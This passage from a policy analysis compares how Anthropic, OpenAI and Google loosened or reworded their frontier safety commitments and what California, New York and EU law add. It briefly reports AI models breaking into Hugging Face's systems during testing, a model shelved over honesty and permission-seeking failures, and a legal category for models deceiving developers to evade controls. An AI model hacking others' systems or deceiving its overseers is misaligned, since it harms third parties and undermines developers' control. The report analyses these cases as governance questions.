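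Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes". It can therefore depart from the practices in the report as long as it discloses noteworthy changes, though it says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. It says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its protections, are "not hard commitments".

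GovAI found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep even the promises that don't depend on anyone else. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. The current version of its policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But a company is always free to pause, so this adds little to what Anthropic has to do.

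### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy lists what the company will do in three situations:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
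| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its risk is contained | Match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| There is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

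"Highly capable" here refers to models that can fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promises to delay therefore don't cover a model whose only critical capability is helping people make biological weapons.

They also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and some are more careful than others. Anthropic has to match its rivals' protection only if all of them can make a strong safety argument, so one careless company is enough to free Anthropic from this requirement. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a given situation applies.

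GovAI explains that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong future protections and could weaken them if its rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might produce similar results if companies had perfect information about each other, but their information is usually poor, so the starting point will likely determine what happens.

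Anthropic accepted some new duties in return. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also explain how its protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees must receive the full reports. Until July, all staff with regular clearance had to receive them.

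### Whether Anthropic broke its word

GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause meant that the old promise had always been conditional. They thought it was better for the company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor, and they valued the new reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

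Other critics focused on what Anthropic's staff had told people about the old policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects several examples. In one, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic who said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the policy committed Anthropic to pause or delay whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. He also cited a promise to set the conditions for halting at the next level, which appears to be the one Anthropic dropped in March 2025.

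Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". He said they also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He argued that Anthropic had benefited greatly from this impression, because it made working there more acceptable to people who worried about AI.

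Hubinger replied that he had said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still had "some heft". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. GovAI's analysis quotes him acknowledging that the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in the new version.

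The policy's text had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have violated it by rewriting it. But people had relied on the promise as employees described it, and Anthropic did too little to correct them. The new policy could also be an improvement even if the change broke a promise. Habryka thought so, calling the old policy unworkable and saying Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. Even so, readers have good reason to put less weight on Anthropic's other promises about the future, including "maintain or improve".

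### OpenAI: from a score to a judgement

OpenAI's first framework (2023) had a fairly definite release rule, which required a model to score medium or below with safeguards in place. The company designed the tests and gave the scores, but outsiders could see what counted as a pass.

Since 2025, OpenAI has instead asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better overall, because it dealt more sensibly with how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked. Both points seem right. The old rule relied on a poor measure, but replacing it with a judgement made OpenAI's decisions harder to challenge.

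The framework still has one rule that looks strict. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The first test of this rule was GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it stopped only part of the work on Astra. When OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, it also described the safeguards it considered sufficient.

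OpenAI can argue that it kept to the rule, because it had worked out the safeguards by the time it confirmed the level. A stricter reader could reply that the halt should have begun on 7 August, since a company that halts only after confirmation may keep developing a dangerous model until then. The rule's wording doesn't settle which reading is right, who has to approve the new standard, or whether OpenAI has to publish it before work resumes.

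OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may settle these questions. In September, OpenAI called safety cases for training an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Safety cases for training remain a goal rather than a requirement until OpenAI codifies them.

#### If a rival releases an unsafe model

The 2025 framework also has a competitor clause, which was a focus of criticism when it appeared, according to Fortune. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to:

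- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. It also makes quiet weakening a breach. The condition on overall risk is much weaker than it looks. A rival's unsafe release raises the overall risk before OpenAI assesses it, so almost any further change may look small by comparison.

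The last condition sets a floor, but it may be very low. If attackers need 100 hours to get past OpenAI's safeguards and 20 to get past the rival's, OpenAI could weaken its own until attackers needed only 21 hours and still be more protective. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore the old level of protection if the rival's safeguards improve.

### Google: from putting work on hold to weighing added risk

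Google DeepMind (2024) said that it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or use other protocols, if safeguards weren't ready in time. The 2026 process has no matching sentence, but Google DeepMind will still deploy a model at a critical level outside the company only after a governance body has accepted the remaining risk, including the safety case. In one respect this is firmer than the 2024 text, which Google described as exploratory. However, Google no longer promises to set a robustness target beforehand, so the people who review the evidence also decide how much is enough.

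Under the 2026 text, Google also takes competitors into account in that decision. It reasons that its own release is "less likely to materially increase risk" if another company's public model has reached the same critical level and has less effective safeguards. Similarly, it may treat its security for model weights as adequate if that security matches what others use for similar models. Google argues that many of these measures help society only if the whole industry adopts them.

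Google treats rivals' safeguards as one factor among several in an ordinary assessment. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce when those safeguards have affected a decision, so outsiders may never learn whether they were decisive.

### How "it adds little risk" can lower everyone's standards

All three companies use some version of the marginal-risk argument, that a developer should judge a release by how much risk it adds to that already posed by other companies' models. The argument can be correct. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker whom Google or OpenAI turns away can use that one.

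The trouble starts when every company reasons this way. The invented example of a weapons project from earlier had 200 expected deaths a year with no model, 290 with a guarded model and 2,000 with an unguarded one. Suppose now that companies A and B have equally capable models, and that attackers always choose the one with weaker safeguards:

| | B has safeguards | B has no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
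| **A has safeguards** | 290 deaths | 2,000 deaths |
| **A has no safeguards** | 2,000 deaths | 2,000 deaths |

If B drops its safeguards, A's safeguards no longer save anyone. They still cost money and annoy customers, so A has a reason to drop them too. Once A has done so, B would save nobody by restoring its own. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds no risk, yet together they add 1,800 expected deaths a year. If both restored their safeguards, they would prevent 1,710 of those deaths.

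The table shows why standards can ratchet down: one company can lower the level of protection for everyone but can't raise it again alone. It also shows why Anthropic wants industry-wide rules, and why Anthropic's argument is a poor reason for any company to weaken safeguards while its rivals still have theirs.

The argument is less persuasive even for a single release, because some attackers will use a model they already know instead of searching for the weakest one. If 40% of the attackers in the example would try only A's model, A's safeguards would still prevent 684 deaths a year after B dropped its own. A company with a very popular product should therefore be especially cautious about claiming that its safeguards make no difference.

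Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, the total rises by 63%. Measuring against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does for biological capabilities, would reveal this increase, but OpenAI's competitor clause has no fixed baseline.

A better competitor clause would set a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on rivals, make any reduction temporary, and require the company to publish the comparison it relied on. Anthropic comes closest, because it promises to maintain existing protections and has rules for disclosing the comparison. It also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguards, which could raise standards.

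### Alleged breaches and actual delays

Companies themselves provide some of the clearest evidence that they have missed their own requirements. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortfalls. Besides the late tests and the missing safety buffer, it had replaced some of its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic said the shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, but also that it needed more flexible rules.

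These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, so a lack of reported breaches at another company may only mean that nobody outside could look.

Mowshowitz also accuses Anthropic of going back on an earlier assurance that it wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Several people remember employees telling them this, but Mowshowitz accepts that the company may never have strictly promised it. This accusation is weaker than the one about pausing, which rests on a published text.

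Steven Adler complained that OpenAI had quietly reduced its commitments on fine-tuned models, which is different from breaking them. More recently, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which carries out its framework, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report were correct, reorganising a team wouldn't necessarily break a rule about release. It could still matter a great deal, because the quality of a judgement such as "sufficiently minimized" depends on the people who make it.

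The delays of 2026 count against these complaints. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for several weeks and shelved GPT-6.1, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which shows that companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But only Astra's delay followed clearly from a capability threshold in a company's main policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it didn't require the company to restrict Mythos. GPT-6.1 fell short on honesty and on asking for permission, neither of which is a capability threshold.

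The companies therefore did more than their thresholds required in two of the three cases. This is encouraging evidence about the people in charge, but weaker evidence that the companies would follow their policies if those people or their incentives changed. Mowshowitz sees more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in its promise to take one later. He also wrote that he will publicly say he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts its own interests.

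## Checking what the law adds to voluntary commitments

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. New York will have a similar law from January 2027, and the European Union already requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models create. None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

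A law can require companies to write and follow their own policies, or it can set a standard that binds every company regardless of its policy. California's and New York's laws are of the first kind, so a company with a weak policy can comply by following it. The EU's law is closer to the second kind, but each company proposes the specific limit it must meet.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
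|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Safeguards needed before release | Those in the company's own framework | Those in the company's own framework | Enough to make the risk acceptable |
| Due by release | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office |
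| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new state office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to have a model withdrawn | None in this law | None in this law | Yes |

### California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that have over $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations, and review those mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

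A large developer therefore needs some kind of release review, but the law doesn't specify what the review has to find. The developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish this on release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

The law is also narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directed Astra through each step of an attack on a bank, the attack might fall outside this definition, even though Astra's safeguards are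 meant to stop that kind of misuse.

Legislators chose this limited approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

### What a company can still change

The company imagined earlier, which promised 500 hours of outside testing before release, would break California's SB 53 if it released a model after only 200. But it could first rewrite its framework to require only 200. The law sets no minimum number of hours, and it gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. The company might therefore change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change weeks later. A court could decide that the old version still applied until the change was published, but the law doesn't settle the point.

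The imagined company also promised a year's notice before changing its rule. SB 53 would make that promise much more valuable, because releasing a model without giving the notice would violate the company's framework. Developers could bind themselves this way, but the notice rule would also have to cover changes to itself.

Without such a rule, the law does little to stop a company from openly abandoning a commitment. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the law would have allowed the company to drop its promise to pause as long as it published its reasons, which it did.

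The law makes it harder to break a rule secretly. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These provisions may be the law's most useful contribution, because outsiders can rarely detect secret breaches.

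### New York's two versions

New York's legislature originally passed a law that set its own standard, which a company could not have escaped by rewriting its policy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court for an order.

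That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

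Hochul had a point, because developers would have had to guess which risks a court would find unreasonable. But courts already judge whether people took reasonable care in many other dangerous activities. The replacement is also no more specific about safeguards, since it lets each company decide on its own.

The final law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California normally gives them 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements.

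New York's only strict condition for release will be that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office before deploying a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can ask for more information, but the law gives it no power to reject a filing because a model's safeguards are weak. Operating without a statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

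### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The details are in a code that the European Commission describes as a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that rejects the code still has to meet the Act's requirements, and following the code isn't conclusive proof that a company has met them.

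Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withhold it as necessary. They must also define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail.

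The safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and suit the way the company releases the model. This is a demanding standard for downloadable models.

Each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In its report, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, and how the risk differs with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test so that officials can see some of the evidence themselves.

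The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full one. Officials may therefore finish reading the case for releasing a model after the public has started using it.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for more safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine under *Article 101*. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

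For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum of $3 million equals about 79 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. One release could involve several violations, but the American fines alone would rarely exceed the revenue from launching a major model a month earlier.

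### OpenAI's legal document and its voluntary one

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it for practices that go beyond the law. The two have different conditions:

| | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
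|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Condition for release | If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" it before deploying the model | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
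| Condition for further development | OpenAI may approve it where the remaining risk is acceptable | At the Critical level, OpenAI halts until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| If a rival releases an unsafe model | No special rule | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

The legal document is stricter in some ways, since it covers much smaller disasters and has no competitor clause. But OpenAI's firmest promise, to halt development at the Critical level, appears only in the voluntary document. The top cyber tier in the legal document describes almost the same abilities as Critical, but reaching it does not automatically require a halt. So the attorney general would find it hard to fine OpenAI under SB 53 just for continuing to develop a Critical model.

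The two frameworks aren't completely separate. OpenAI writes in the legal one that they "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of how it governs deployment. A prosecutor might argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework.

The ban on misleading statements could also apply to voluntary promises. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on behalf of OpenAI that the company would slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". If OpenAI did not intend to do this, the statement could break California law. If it meant the promise and later changed its mind, the good-faith exception would probably protect it.

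A company has a sensible reason to keep two documents. If it risks a fine for every broken promise, it will be reluctant to make experimental ones, and a voluntary policy gives it room to try stricter rules. But this also shows a weakness in SB 53, which penalises a company for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making only easy ones.

OpenAI can change both of its documents. Material updates to the legal one go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI promises to publish them within 30 days, the longest California allows. OpenAI also calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but two careful testers could easily disagree about whether a model meets the middle one, which depends on whether it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift".

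### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine, lawsuit or formal inquiry into a model's release under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months. California keeps incident reports confidential and won't publish its first summary of them until 2027 at the earliest, so officials may have asked questions that aren't public.

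The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much can fall outside these laws. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in may not have fit any of these categories. Lehane has since called for a requirement that companies notify an organisation in writing when their models break into its systems.

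The strongest official action against a frontier model in 2026 was the federal order in June, unrelated to these laws, that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after release.

### Whether a regulator should hold the gate

Members of Congress want to give the federal government a regular role in releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

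The main argument for these powers is that companies now judge their own safeguards while competing for customers. Lehane, who represents one of those companies, acknowledges that they "largely set their own rules". A regulator could also require safeguards from every company at once, which neither company A nor company B in the earlier example could do alone. OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements partly for this reason, though it hopes to shape them and wants them to apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories.

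A regulator also needs enough skilled people to judge a complicated safety case. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office had too few. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but noted estimates that hundreds of models could soon pass the computing threshold. Governments can fix the staff shortage, as Britain's AI Security Institute showed when it used higher pay and faster hiring to recruit from the leading companies.

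Speed is harder to fix. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about 11 weeks before it published the system card for GPT-6.2, so a two-month review would have taken up most of that time. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster caused by a model they had approved, but might never learn that defenders could have prevented an attack if a model had been released earlier. And a national regulator can't stop people from downloading a dangerous model that a foreign company has published.

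Requiring a regulator's approval before release, or letting the regulator block a release, would not prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face incident, unless the regulator could also intervene earlier.

The two powers differ most when the regulator is slow. A delay keeps the model from the public if companies need approval, but lets it through if the regulator can only block a release. For hosted models, a blocking power seems the better choice while regulators are short of staff, provided they receive the safety case several weeks before launch. A company can withdraw a hosted model if officials find a problem later. It can't recall published weights, so the case for prior approval is much stronger for a downloadable model with a critical capability.
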